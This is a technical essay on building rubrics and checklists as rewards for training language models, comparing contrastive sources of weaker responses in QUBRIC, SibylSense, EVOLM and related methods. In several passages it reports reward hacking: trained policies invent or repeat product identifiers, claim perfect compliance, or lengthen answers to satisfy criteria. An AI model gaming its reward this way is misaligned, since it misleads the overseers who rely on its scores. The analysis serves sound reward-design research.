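The question about Spanish still caught a fault in training. One printed response is the jumbled translation from earlier, and a bad response to the dyspraxia prompt switches to Chinese mid-sentence. Both probably came from the 7-billion-parameter model being trained, which wrote its responses at a temperature of 1.3. A temperature that high makes unlikely words much more common, so these faults may come more from the temperature than from the model's usual behavior. A strong model at an ordinary temperature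 would rarely fail the question.

The question about "dense" didn't separate the two sentences about a forest, which got almost the same score. One of them conveys the word's meaning better by describing trees so close together that little sunlight reaches the ground. A more demanding checklist could reward that, but the user only wanted a sentence, so similar scores seem fair.

The dyspraxia checklist is more worrying because none of its five questions covers whether the explanation is true. A fluent response with three invented effects could pass them all, and models become more fluent as they get larger.

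These examples don't prove that the weak candidates caused the easy questions. The paper doesn't include the candidates for these prompts, and a model could have written every question from the prompt alone. Some requests are also so simple that there is little else to check.

The link is clearer in CDRRM, the method from Liu and colleagues. Its rule against summaries cut off mid-sentence comes directly from a rejected response that breaks off, and so does the similar rule in the JavaScript example. The rule has a d of 1 for those two pairs but a d of 0 for any two complete responses, however different their quality.

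A rule against responses that break off may not describe a weakness of the model that wrote the response, since this usually happens because the response has reached a length limit. CDRRM writes new rules for each pair, so such a rule does little harm there. In a stored checklist, it would take up space that could go to a harder question.

### Why telling good from excellent matters in training

Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that yes/no criteria separate poor responses from acceptable ones well enough, but are worse at separating good responses from excellent ones. If so, a model trained with these criteria would get plenty of guidance at first but less as it improved.

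Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why this matters. Suppose we rank all the responses a model might give to a prompt by their true quality, from 0 to 1. A response of quality 0.9 is better than 90% of what the model writes before training. A flawed reward gives a response of quality q the score f(q) instead of q.

Training makes each response more or less likely in proportion to e^(reward/β). The number β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point, and a smaller β lets it move further. The average quality after training is then:

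average quality = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

Here u is the reward, and f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of a response that earns it. The exponential weights high rewards much more than low ones. For β = 0.2, the top tenth of the rewards gets about 40% of the total weight and the bottom tenth about 0.4%, so a mistake about the best responses matters far more than the same mistake about the worst.

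If a reward ranks the better half of the responses in reverse order, the average quality given by the formula approaches 0.5, the model's starting point, as β shrinks. If the reward instead reverses the worse half, the average still approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues also calculate that a reward that correctly ranks only the top 10% of responses comes close to the ideal result once training has moved the model a moderate distance.

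A checklist that gives every strong response full marks has a milder fault, since it ties those responses instead of reversing their order. The theorem doesn't cover ties, because it assumes that the rewards are spread as evenly as true quality. But under the same training rule, if the better half of the responses all earned full marks, training could make those responses more likely but couldn't choose among them, and average quality would level off at about 0.75. With a real judge, quality could then fall, because small errors in the judge's answers would decide between responses that should tie.

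### Good pairs and great pairs

To test this idea, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt without seeing any responses. They then gave it two responses to the prompt and had it revise the rubric to distinguish between them. Both responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in "good" pairs and from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in "great" pairs.

Two more versions repeated the revision with four great pairs, each time using the two responses that scored highest on the current rubric. One of these versions took its responses from 16 leading models of the time. The researchers used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, the online method from the previous section. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. LMArena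 is a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

| Rubric | Hand-picked general prompts | LMArena prompts | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
| Four great pairs, 16 models | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

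One great pair did better than one good pair in every column, by 3 to 4 points in three of them and by 0.3 on the LMArena prompts. The gap also appears on benchmarks with expert-written rubrics. On HealthBench, the good pair lowered the score from 30.0 to 29.1, while the great pair raised it to 31.6. On a finance benchmark, the good pair made no difference and the great pair added 1.4 points.

The gains from four pairs are larger, but they combine the effects of revising the rubric over more rounds and using strong responses. A version with four good pairs would have shown how much the extra rounds contribute alone.

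The researchers also checked how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better. For pairs from Qwen3-8B, agreement was 40.3% for the prompt-only rubrics, 42.2% for those revised with one good pair, 45.8% with one great pair and 49.2% with four great pairs. These figures are below 50% because ties count as wrong. For pairs from the weaker base model, the figures were 66.2%, 67.9%, 66.7% and 68.9%, in the same order.

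All the rubrics were therefore much worse at telling strong responses apart than weak ones, and great pairs helped mainly with the strong ones. Each figure comes from 1,000 prompts and has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference between one good pair and one great pair is suggestive at best. The improvement from 40.3% to 49.2% is too large to be due to chance.

A medical example shows how a pair of great responses can change a rubric. The patient's symptoms pointed to a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses identified it. The first rubric covered the diagnosis, its urgency and the reasons for each symptom, and both responses scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then made some smaller changes and added a criterion on urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response mentioned. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

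If one response had named the wrong disease, the first rubric would have separated them without the criterion on imaging. So it is a little surprising that the two kinds of pair led to such similar revisions overall. In medicine, 56% of the revisions that split a complex criterion into parts came from great pairs, and 57% of those that added a penalty came from good pairs. Most other types of revision were divided about evenly between the two.

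GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the trained models, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences. The researchers chose this setup to avoid disagreements between a writer and a judge, and the expert benchmarks partly address the concern. A more important limit for the argument here is that both responses in a one-pair comparison came from the same model, so the experiment varies how good the responses are but not how far apart they are. WildChecklists differs from it in both respects.

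### Are a small model's own faults the right ones?

Weak candidates are less of a concern when the checklist is for training a 7B model. The checklist has to cover what that model gets wrong, even if it can't separate the best models.

The coffee example supports this reply. In GRPO, a model learns from differences between its own responses, so a criterion is useful only if some of those responses pass and others fail. Two responses from the 7B model would differ 42% of the time on the criterion about the main result, but only 4% of the time on the criterion about cause, because the model almost never meets that one. The criterion about cause would be valuable for training a strong model, but the 7B model would learn very little from it at first.

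The training results from Viswanathan and colleagues are consistent with the reply. Their contrastive checklists used candidate responses from models no larger than the one being trained, and mostly did better than direct checklists. But they didn't try stronger candidates, so their results can't show that weak ones were the better choice.

The experiment with great pairs suggests the opposite. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base won only 5.2% of comparisons on the general prompts, so the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro were far above its level. They still produced better rubrics for it than weaker responses did. One possible reason is that some things only strong models do, such as mentioning urgent imaging, are easy for a weaker model to learn, so a criterion that is hard for it before training may become easy.

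Zhang and colleagues didn't build rubrics from the base model's own responses, which would have been the fairest test of the reply, but they did train ordinary reward models on such responses in medicine. A reward model trained on the base model's own responses led to a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for one trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses. They think the second reward model learned superficial features of Gemini's writing, and that rubrics avoid this problem because their criteria are explicit. Rubrics probably don't avoid it completely, since a rubric can also reward a superficial feature.

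Even if the reply is right, it holds only for a while, because the model passes more of the questions as it learns, and a question it always passes gives no further guidance. In longer training runs in medicine and finance, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with prompt-only rubrics, or with rubrics revised only once, improved early and then got rapidly worse. This happened even when the single revision used a great pair. Rubrics revised several times with varied, strong responses delayed the decline until late in training.

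### Can the writer add what no response showed?

Another reply is that the model writing the checklist can use its own knowledge to add requirements that it hasn't seen a response break. For example, a good model could require a summary of the coffee study to mention the problem with inferring cause, even if no candidate summary does.

The medical rubric gives this reply only weak support. GPT-4.1's instructions include a rule of thumb that a response should fail about half of the criteria, but both responses passed eight of the nine criteria it wrote from the prompt alone. Both failed the ninth, which required a disclaimer telling the reader to seek medical care, but a disclaimer does little to make a diagnosis excellent. GPT-4.1 included imaging only after it had compared the responses.

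Tkachenko and colleagues try to get more criteria from the writer's responses with a step called completeness probing. A model writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion in the current rubric. A separate reviewer, which sees the task and the response but not the rubric, lists what a high-quality answer would still need. The relevant omissions then become new criteria. For the coffee summary, the model would write a response that was on topic and correct about the main result, and the reviewer might notice that it didn't address cause.

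Completeness probing is a sensible way to look for requirements that every candidate fails, and "headroom" for stronger future models is one of the method's stated aims. The complete method's scores agreed with expert-rubric scores 9% better than the best alternative's did. That figure covers several steps, so it doesn't show how much completeness probing adds. The reviewer is also a language model, and it can't detect an omission without knowledge of what belongs there.

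Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, give a reason to doubt how much a writer can supply by itself. They had three models write rubrics for 105 health questions from HealthBench, which also has rubrics written by experts. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each question and then edited its answer, changing as little as possible, until it passed every criterion in a model-written rubric. If that rubric contained what experts look for, the edited answer should also meet more of the experts' criteria. The measure is:

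transfer = net number of expert criteria gained ÷ number of expert criteria that the original answer failed

Edits based on rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B did not improve the answers on the expert rubric. Edits based on rubrics from Opus-5, a leading model, improved them by a statistically significant but small amount. Edits in the opposite direction had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6-Terra changed its answers to fail the model-written rubric, the answers also failed many more of the experts' criteria.

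The models were therefore better at describing what would make an answer worse than what would make a good answer better. They wrote these rubrics from the question alone, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of contrasting good and bad responses. But a writer that has seen only weak responses must still rely on what it already knows for everything those responses don't show. Some of the experts' requirements may also have been impossible to guess from the question, which would make the models look worse than they are.

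### When full marks are fair

Every strong model may score 100% on a checklist because the checklist is too vague or because the models behave alike. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives an example of each. In the first, scoring the same responses with a more precise rubric widened the spread between models from 26% to 30% of the scale. In the second, on emotional support, the rubric already had a concrete test of whether a model recognises signs of a crisis and directs the user to professional help, and the leading models scored about equally well because they behaved alike.

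The practical test is to make the rubric more precise and see whether the scores spread out. If they don't, ranking the models requires harder prompts rather than more precise questions. That is probably true of the sentences with "dense", but it isn't true of the coffee summaries, because 40% of the strong model's responses have a real fault that the short checklist misses.

### An experiment to separate level from gap

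Most of the evidence comes from experiments that varied something other than the gap between the candidate responses. *From Cases to Criteria* (2026), for instance, compares three rubric writers of different strength. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing the gap, since they varied the level of the responses.

A better test would have one model write checklists of equal length for the same prompts, from five different inputs:

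- the prompt alone
- responses from a 0.5B and a 7B model
- responses from a 7B model and a much stronger one
- responses from a 0.5B model and the much stronger one
- two responses from the strong model, ranked by experts.

The researchers would then score new responses from all three models and count how often each checklist gave two responses the same score when experts saw a clear difference. They would also train a small model and a strong one with each checklist. If the worry about weak candidates is right, the checklist from the two smallest models should produce the most ties among the strong model's responses. That checklist might still train the small model best. If so, the right candidates would depend on which model the checklist is for.

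## Where should the weaker responses come from?

The best source for training a model is probably the model's own responses, because they contain the faults it still has. Smaller models are cheaper to run, but their faults may be too obvious. Researchers have also tried deliberately flawed responses, responses from a model that has learned to pass the existing criteria, and responses from earlier in training. None of these studies compares all the sources, and the few direct comparisons show small differences.

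### The policy model against a teacher

*QUBRIC* contrasts a response from the policy model with one from a stronger teacher. The policy model in the main experiments has 32 billion parameters, and a model with 235 billion writes the rubrics. The instructions tell the writer which response is better and set four tasks:

- turn each explicit constraint in the prompt into a criterion
- add what the better response does well and the worse one lacks
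- add what both responses have in common
- find flaws in the worse response and describe the correct behaviour.

The third task covers requirements that every response meets, which pure contrast misses. Suppose both summaries of the coffee study report the main result, but only the teacher's explains that the study can't show cause. Pure contrast then produces a single criterion, about cause. The policy could write at length about the study's limits, leave out the main result, and lose no reward. Under the QUBRIC instructions, reporting the main result becomes a critical criterion with a weight of 3, compared with 1 for an optional criterion.

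Shared content isn't always essential, though. If both summaries open by explaining what caffeine is, that explanation counts as critical under the same instruction. Language models share many habits, so this could happen fairly often.

To test whether the contrast helped, the researchers also had the writer produce rubrics from the teacher's response alone, then trained the same policy with each set of rubrics.

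| Rubrics used in training | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | IFEval | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 71.0 | 51.6 | 84.0 | 40.2 |
| From the teacher's response alone | 71.1 | 53.9 | 82.7 | 44.2 |
| From both responses | 76.5 | 58.9 | 82.3 | 44.5 |

On hard prompts, the rubrics written without the policy's response brought almost no improvement, while the contrastive ones added 5.5 points. On IFEval and MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, the two sets did about equally well. This is further evidence that contrast helps in training. But both rubric writers saw a teacher's response, so the experiment doesn't compare contrastive rubrics with directly generated ones.

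The contrast doesn't account for all of those points, because removing other parts of the method lowered the score as much. One such part is a filter that keeps a prompt only if the untrained policy passes 20% to 50% of the prompt's criteria. Without the filter, the score on hard prompts was 69.7.

Another part of QUBRIC rewrites vague prompts before contrasting responses. One user asked what testosterone level is safe in men. A careless rewrite asked for the limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and four sampled responses failed all six of the resulting criteria. Comparing responses reveals little if the policy can't answer the question at all. The QUBRIC rewrite described an athlete's test result and asked about that case, and 10 of its 13 criteria separated the four responses.

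A teacher's responses can expose omissions that the policy's own responses would all share, which comparing only weak candidates would miss. Figures from a shopping assistant suggest that the policy can usually learn to fix these omissions. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model met 60.4% of the shopping criteria with one attempt and 87.8% with eight, so it could already produce most of the desired behaviour.

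The main risk is that the teacher's incidental choices become requirements. For a request to build a form for editing a user profile, one rubric required a date of birth and a function called "getErrorMessage", neither of which the user had asked for. Rewriting the prompt reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A rewritten prompt about software testing led to a criterion requiring two particular programs, Cypress and Selenium, although other tools would presumably work too.

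The rubrics also stay fixed once training starts, so they can't cover faults that emerge later. In the shopping experiments, rubrics for individual prompts raised average helpfulness to 69.7, compared with 54.8 for a model trained only on rewards that a program could verify. But duplicate recommendations rose from 2.8% to 13.2%, and invented product identifiers from 11.3% to 29.5%, because the policy had learned to satisfy some criteria by repeating or inventing products. Five general criteria, applied to every prompt, reduced these rates to 1.6% and 7.7% while lowering helpfulness by less than a point.

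QUBRIC did not repeat the experiment with different teachers because regenerating the teacher's responses would have cost too much, so it is unclear how much the choice of teacher matters.

### A response that is worse on purpose

A teacher's and a policy's responses may differ in dozens of ways. *Support Vector Rubrics* instead aims for near misses. A model receives a prompt and a good response, with instructions to write an alternative that "looks plausible to a casual reader" but is worse on at least one substantive point, and not to signal the flaw.

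The method first derives a bank of about 1,000 criteria from existing preference pairs, then uses these flawed responses to improve the bank. It calculates which pairs the current criteria handle badly and writes flawed responses only for those, so that new criteria cover the cases that are still hard.

For each criterion, a judge looks at both responses, gives each a pass or a fail, and says which is better. If only the chosen response passes, the criterion scores 1, and if only the rejected one passes, it scores −1. If both pass or both fail, it scores 0. The method then adds 0.25 if the judge thinks the chosen response is better on that criterion and subtracts 0.25 if not. The result, z, lies between −1.25 and 1.25. The margin for the whole pair is:

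F = sum of α × w × z over all the criteria

A small neural network predicts α, the relevance of a criterion to this prompt, from the prompt's words. For most criteria α is zero, so a criterion about code doesn't affect a poem's score. The weight w is how much the criterion counts in general, and it is never negative.

In WildChecklists, a language model assigns the importance weights directly. Here, training fits both α and w to about 35,000 human-labelled preference pairs. It minimises log(1 + e^(−F)), which is large when F is negative and shrinks as the chosen response outscores the rejected one by more. Training also discourages the network from selecting nearly identical criteria.

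A pair is a "support pair" if F is 0.2 or less, meaning that the criteria favour the wrong response or barely favour the right one. The name comes from support vector machines, a type of classifier whose boundary depends only on the examples closest to it.

Consider the rice prompt with the same chosen response as before, which says to refrigerate the rice within an hour and mentions bacteria. Suppose that the rejected response gives the same advice without the reason. A model then writes a flawed response, which keeps the reason but says that the rice can stay on the counter for six hours. With invented weights, the judge's answers might give these margins:

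| Criterion | α × w | z against the rejected response | z against the flawed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives safe advice | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gives reasons | 0.08 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Keeps to the point | 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Margin F** | | **0.175** | **0.055** |

The first margin is below 0.2, so this is a support pair. The flawed response has an even smaller margin because the judge accepts its advice as safe. The method adds the hardest alternative, here the flawed response, to the training data and looks for what separates it from the chosen response. This might produce a criterion on whether the response gives a safe time limit for storing food. The original rejected response would not have led to that criterion, because its time limit was fine.

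The process ran for three rounds, each of which removed redundant or rarely useful criteria. It took about 20 GPU-hours in total, after which the bank could be used for new prompts without writing more rubrics.

RubricBench is a set of 1,147 response pairs with misleading surface features. The judge picked the better response in 59.0% of these pairs when it used rubrics it had written from the prompt alone, 82.8% when it used the bank, and 83.1% when it used rubrics that people had written for each prompt.

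Only a small part of that improvement came from the flawed responses:

| Version | Accuracy on RubricBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 82.8 |
| Without flawed responses | 79.0 |
| Without singling out support pairs | 77.6 |
| With equal weights for the selected criteria | 64.3 |

The weights mattered far more than the extra responses. A single criterion per prompt was enough to reach 81.5%, so the method succeeds largely by finding the one criterion that shows which response in a pair is better. The bank barely helped on three more general benchmarks, where the judge averaged 87.2% with it and 87.0% without any rubric.

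The bank is also less similar to the human rubrics than the 0.3-point gap suggests. On 152 pairs, the judge was right only with the bank, and on 155 it was right only with the human rubrics. Overall accuracy was therefore about equal, but the judge made different mistakes with each. On safety, the human rubrics were clearly better, at 92.5% against the bank's 83.8%.

The bank lacks some basic criteria, such as whether a response did the task. When one user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions over the polished text. Of the bank's 159 criteria for code, 118 concern format. Only 33 of its 1,024 criteria concern safety, because the original preference data contain few refusals.

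Responses written to contain a flaw evidently didn't fill these gaps. A model asked for a plausible response with a subtle flaw is unlikely to skip the task altogether, and it can only add flaws to the kinds of response already in the data.

The response meant to be flawed may also be no worse than the original. The method treats the original as better because the model was told to write a worse one, but the model may fail to introduce a real flaw, or may even improve the response by accident. The selection step makes this more likely to matter because it picks the response with the smallest margin, and a response as good as the original will tend to have a small margin. Separately checking that each flawed response is actually worse would help.

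The researchers acknowledge that they tested the bank only on choosing between responses. Whether it would work as a reward in training is unknown.

### A model that has learned to pass the rubric

A model trained on a rubric soon satisfies most of it, so any remaining flaws in its responses must be ones the rubric misses. *SibylSense* uses these flaws to find new criteria.

The method needs a few reference answers from experts, eight per task in most experiments. A model writes four answers to each of the same questions, and a rubric writer proposes criteria that might separate them from the expert's. A judge then scores every answer on every criterion:

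value of a criterion = score of the expert's answer − average score of the model's answers

This is close to d from the previous section, with an expert's answer in place of the better model's. The method also subtracts a penalty if the judge's scores vary across repeated scorings. It stores the criteria and their values in a memory, sorted by category, and shows the rubric writer the best criteria from each category for use in writing the next rubric. The rubric writer's weights never change.

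Once the values stop improving, the researchers train the answering model on the current rubrics with GRPO. They then collect new answers from the trained model and repeat the search for criteria. They also suggest finding difficult answers by prompting a model or searching possible revisions, but they use only training in their experiments.

In one medical example, a 69-year-old man has had stroke symptoms for five hours, and scans suggest a blockage in a large artery. The expert recommends removing the clot mechanically and explains why a clot-dissolving drug is less suitable after five hours. The first model answers were easy to reject because they were indirect or padded. After training, the model gave a detailed and plausible answer but didn't clearly compare the two treatments. The rubric writer then added a criterion requiring answers to explain why the recommended treatment is better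 than the alternatives.

The benefit varied by task. The researchers used the rubrics to train a model with 8 billion parameters and compared its answers before and after training.

| Rubrics used in training | Win rate in medicine (%) | Win rate on government reports (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From a prompt with a few examples | 51.2 | 48.9 |
| SibylSense, original answers only | 56.0 | 52.6 |
| SibylSense, with answers from the trained model | 60.6 | 52.9 |

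A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the untrained model. The new answers added 4.6 points in medicine and almost nothing for summaries of government reports. The version with new answers also had more time to refine its memory, which may account for some of the gain in medicine.

Experts' answers differ from models' answers in style as well as quality, so comparing them can produce criteria that only test style. Before the new answers arrived, some of the most valuable medical criteria, with values up to the maximum of 1, were to avoid markdown formatting, write a single paragraph and leave out LaTeX, a notation for formulas. The experts' answers were evidently short and plain, so a formatting rule could separate them perfectly from a chatbot's without testing medical knowledge.

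The expert's answer also limits what the method can reward. If the trained model mentions a useful precaution that the expert left out, a criterion for that precaution gets a negative value. This matters little while the model is weak, but it would matter more as the model approached the expert's level.

Each new set of answers requires a full run of reinforcement learning, which the researchers did on 24 GPUs. This way of getting bad answers therefore takes the most compute, although the run also produces a better model.

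### The current model against a recent version

It is cheaper to look for new faults during a training run that is happening anyway. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start with a human-written rubric for each prompt and add criteria at every training step:

1. The current policy writes eight responses to the prompt.
2. A control model, either the policy before training or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more.
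3. Another model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
4. It turns the useful differences into weighted criteria, and a further step merges duplicates. About eight new criteria remain.
5. The policy learns from its scores on the old and new criteria together.

One example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two responses do this and get full marks, but one adds an irrelevant remark about how the resulting solid behaves in acid, and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing them could lead to one criterion that penalizes irrelevant detail and another that rewards the useful addition.

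Nobody labels either response as better, so o3-mini must decide which differences matter. It must base every new criterion on something in one of the responses rather than on its own knowledge. It is also instructed to write criteria that separate helpful responses from those "gaming the system". Such criteria could catch faults like the claims of perfect compliance that appeared when Liu and Wang trained a policy with Rubric-ARM. Responses from before training would hardly ever contain such faults.

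Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose that a response's true quality is a weighted sum of many criteria, and that the rubric contains only some of them. The error in each training update then has an upper limit:

error ≤ S × total weight of the missing criteria

The factor S depends on how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit, but this result assumes that every criterion in the rubric is true. If o3-mini adds a false criterion, its weight also enters the sum and raises the limit. The argument supports adding good criteria, which few people would dispute, but it can't show that comparing responses produces them.

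The experiments give some evidence that it does. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 3,400 prompts, just over half of them expert questions in science and mathematics. They report improvements of up to 8% over training with the human-written rubrics alone. The tests included prompts with fixed human-written rubrics, so the policy wasn't just scoring well on criteria that had appeared during its training.

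The previous step's policy was about as good a control as the policy from before training, if not better. This is a little surprising, because one training step changes a model very little, so most differences between the two sets of responses must come from chance variation. Perhaps the benefit comes mainly from comparing several current responses closely, and an older model isn't needed.

The extra work is eight comparisons for every prompt at every step, plus generating the control's responses and grading more criteria. The main risk is that o3-mini rewards a difference that doesn't matter. The human-written criteria limit the damage because there are many of them, averaging about 10 per general prompt and 18 per expert prompt, and they still apply throughout. A project without such rubrics would have less protection.

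### Treating later responses as better

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses neither human-written rubrics nor a strong outside model. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, both answers questions and writes the rubrics, and a fixed judge with 1.7 billion parameters applies them. Training alternates between 50 steps of learning to answer and 50 steps of learning to write rubrics, starting with answering.

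The preference pairs come from the model's own history. The system stores recent responses and pairs a current response with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. It labels the current response as better. The rubric writer then proposes several rubrics, and each receives this reward:

reward = 0.7 × (score of the later response − score of the earlier one) + 0.3 × format

The format term is 1 if the rubric has a valid structure and 0 if not. The writer is given only the question, not the two responses, so the contrast affects its training but isn't part of its input, much as in OpenRubrics. During training, it learned to write more specific criteria. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model listed general steps, while the trained one gave 80% of the weight to whether the answer was 144.

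Using a model's earlier responses as the weaker ones assumes that its later responses are better. Even when the model is improving, the later response in any given pair is only slightly more likely to be the better one. Suppose the model's success rate on some task rises from 70% to 75%. The later response is right and the earlier one wrong in 0.75 × 0.30, or 22.5%, of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.25 × 0.70, or 17.5%. Among pairs where only one response is right, labeling the later response as better is correct only about 56% of the time.

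Random errors of this kind mostly slow learning down, but a steady drift is more dangerous. Let p be the share of pairs in which the later response does better on some criterion, and let m be the gap in scores between the two responses. The average reward from the criterion is then proportional to:

p × m − (1 − p) × m = (2p − 1) × m

A criterion that measures correctness perfectly has a p of 0.56 in this example and earns 0.12m. If the later response is also longer in 90% of pairs, a criterion that rewards length earns 0.8m. The rubric writer would learn to reward length, and the policy would write still longer responses and would appear from the labels to be improving. If the policy got worse, a criterion that measured correctness would earn a negative reward.

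This drift is common enough to worry about. In the *QUBRIC* experiments, responses grew 56% longer when the policy trained on unrewritten prompts.

Li and colleagues also tried two sources that don't depend on time. In one, the model reads a good response, guesses which question it answers, and answers the guessed question. The new response tends to miss the point of the original question, so comparing the two exposes irrelevance. In the other, the model answers once with a rubric in view and once without, and the answer written with the rubric counts as better. This is somewhat circular, because if the rubric makes a pointless demand, the model writes an answer that meets it, and similar rubrics are then rewarded for preferring that answer.

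| Source of the pairs | Rubric accuracy on RewardBench 2 (%) | Average policy score on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later responses | 46.0 | 69.3 |
| Answers to a guessed question | 48.1 | 68.6 |
| Answers with and without a rubric | 48.4 | 68.6 |
| All three | 49.3 | 67.8 |

In this comparison, the most direct one available, the choice of source made little difference. Using earlier and later responses gave the best policy, but only by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Combining all three sources gave the most accurate rubrics but the worst policy. The paper is inconsistent about its main model, which uses all three sources in the method description but only earlier and later responses in the results table.

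Changing the time between the two responses made little difference either. The policy averaged 68.6 with gaps of 5 to 20 steps, 69.3 with 20 to 100, and 68.9 with 100 to 300. Longer gaps should make the labels more reliable if the model keeps improving, but they also make the faults easier to spot, and the two effects may roughly cancel out.

The overall results suggest the assumption held well enough here. A policy trained on rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 67.5, so learning to write rubrics added 1.8 points. That gain comes entirely from two coding benchmarks, and the average over the other ten fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, the benchmark closest to ordinary chat, the score fell from 45.9 to 42.2. Code either works or doesn't, so progress on it may be steadier than on open-ended writing, where a later response is often different but no better.

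A comparison with expert rubrics is also mildly reassuring. On health questions, the trained writer's rubrics ranked pairs of responses in the same order as expert rubrics 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the untrained writer's. If the writer had mainly learned to reward drift, this agreement would probably have fallen. A team using this method could check for drift during training by having people compare a few hundred pairs of earlier and later responses, and stop if people no longer preferred the later ones.

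### The sources compared

The sources suit different stages of a project. A teacher's responses are useful before training, to find what the policy lacks. Comparisons during training can catch faults that didn't exist at the start. Responses with deliberate flaws make the most sense for a judge that has to tell two good responses apart, since nobody has shown that they help in training.

| Source | Fault exposed | Label needed | Main hazard |
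|---|---|---|---|
| Policy model against a teacher, as in *QUBRIC* | Content the policy leaves out | None, if the teacher is reliably better | The teacher's incidental choices become requirements |
| Deliberately flawed response, as in *Support Vector Rubrics* | Subtle errors in a good response | Existing preference pairs | The flawed response may not be worse |
| Model trained on the current rubric, as in *SibylSense* | Whatever the current rubric misses | A few expert answers | Criteria may copy the experts' style |
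| Current policy against a control, as in the work of Rezaei and colleagues | New faults and strengths that appear during training | None for the pairs, but human-written rubrics to start from | The writer may reward differences that don't matter |
| Later responses against earlier ones, as in the work of Li and colleagues | Faults the policy is growing out of | None, because time serves as the label | Any steady drift counts as improvement |

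## How can a real quality criterion be told from an accidental difference?

Any difference between a good response and a bad one could explain why the good one is better, so a single pair can't show which differences are real criteria. Checking a difference against new responses rules out most coincidences, but not properties that tend to accompany quality, such as length and formatting. Ruling those out requires changing one property, keeping the rest of the response the same, and seeing whether the quality changes.

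### The arithmetic of coincidence

In the earlier leftover rice example, the chosen response puts the rice in the fridge and the rejected one leaves it out overnight. The chosen response is also longer (32 words against 27), contains a contraction and has no exclamation marks. Any of these four differences could explain the label equally well, so a model that writes criteria from this pair has to rely on its own knowledge to ignore the last three. That is easy here but harder when an irrelevant property sounds desirable, such as opening with a definition.

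Suppose the responses in each pair differ in 40 irrelevant properties, and each property favours the chosen response half the time. The number expected to fit all of k pairs is then:

expected number = 40 × (1/2)^k

Real criteria can fail this test too, since the better response may not be better in every respect. The last column shows how often a real criterion would fit every pair if it favoured the better response 80% of the time.

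| Pairs | Irrelevant properties that fit every pair | Chance that the real criterion fits every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.04 | 11% |

Suppose a real criterion favours the chosen response in 80% of pairs, and an irrelevant property does so in half. Requiring a criterion to favour the chosen response in all of ten pairs removes almost all the irrelevant properties, but also about nine in ten of the real criteria. Requiring at least 15 of 20 pairs works better, because about 80% of the real criteria then pass and only about 2% of the irrelevant properties do.

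The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, and often they aren't. Four responses ranked by quality give six pairs, but those pairs share responses, so the chance that their order by length matches their order by quality is 1 in 24, not the 1 in 64 that six independent pairs would give. Pairs can also share a cause. If one model wrote all the better responses and another wrote all the worse ones, a consistent feature of the first model's responses, such as a closing summary, can distinguish better from worse in every pair, however many there are.

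It also assumes that the two responses differ in every property in every pair. In practice, both responses often have a property or both lack it, so the pair provides no evidence about that property. Suppose each property differs in only 40% of pairs, and we drop a property only when the rejected response has it and the preferred one doesn't. Each property then has an 80% chance of surviving each pair, so about four of the 40 properties survive ten pairs.

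### A pair can't test its own criteria

The consistency filter in OpenRubrics tests a rubric on the same responses that produced it, so all 20 of the irrelevant properties that fit a pair would pass. For example, "Is the response more than 30 words long?" would pass because it leads the judge to choose the right response about rice.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this kind of test can overstate how well a set of criteria works. They chose up to 30 general principles whose majority vote best reproduced people's choices in a set of pairs. The vote matched 69.5% of the choices in those pairs, but only 60.7% in new ones. Guessing would match 50%, so nearly half of the vote's advantage over guessing disappeared. Criteria tested on only one pair should fare worse, since these principles had at least been tested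 on a whole dataset.

### Why length and formatting are the usual culprits

Most irrelevant properties favour each side about equally often, but length and formatting don't. Raters and judge models tend to choose long, tidy responses, and careful answers are often longer. If the chosen response is longer in 70% of pairs, a criterion that rewards length has a 42% chance of passing the 15-of-20 rule, compared with 2% for one that favours each side equally often. With a threshold of 60%, collecting more pairs would only make the length criterion more likely to pass.

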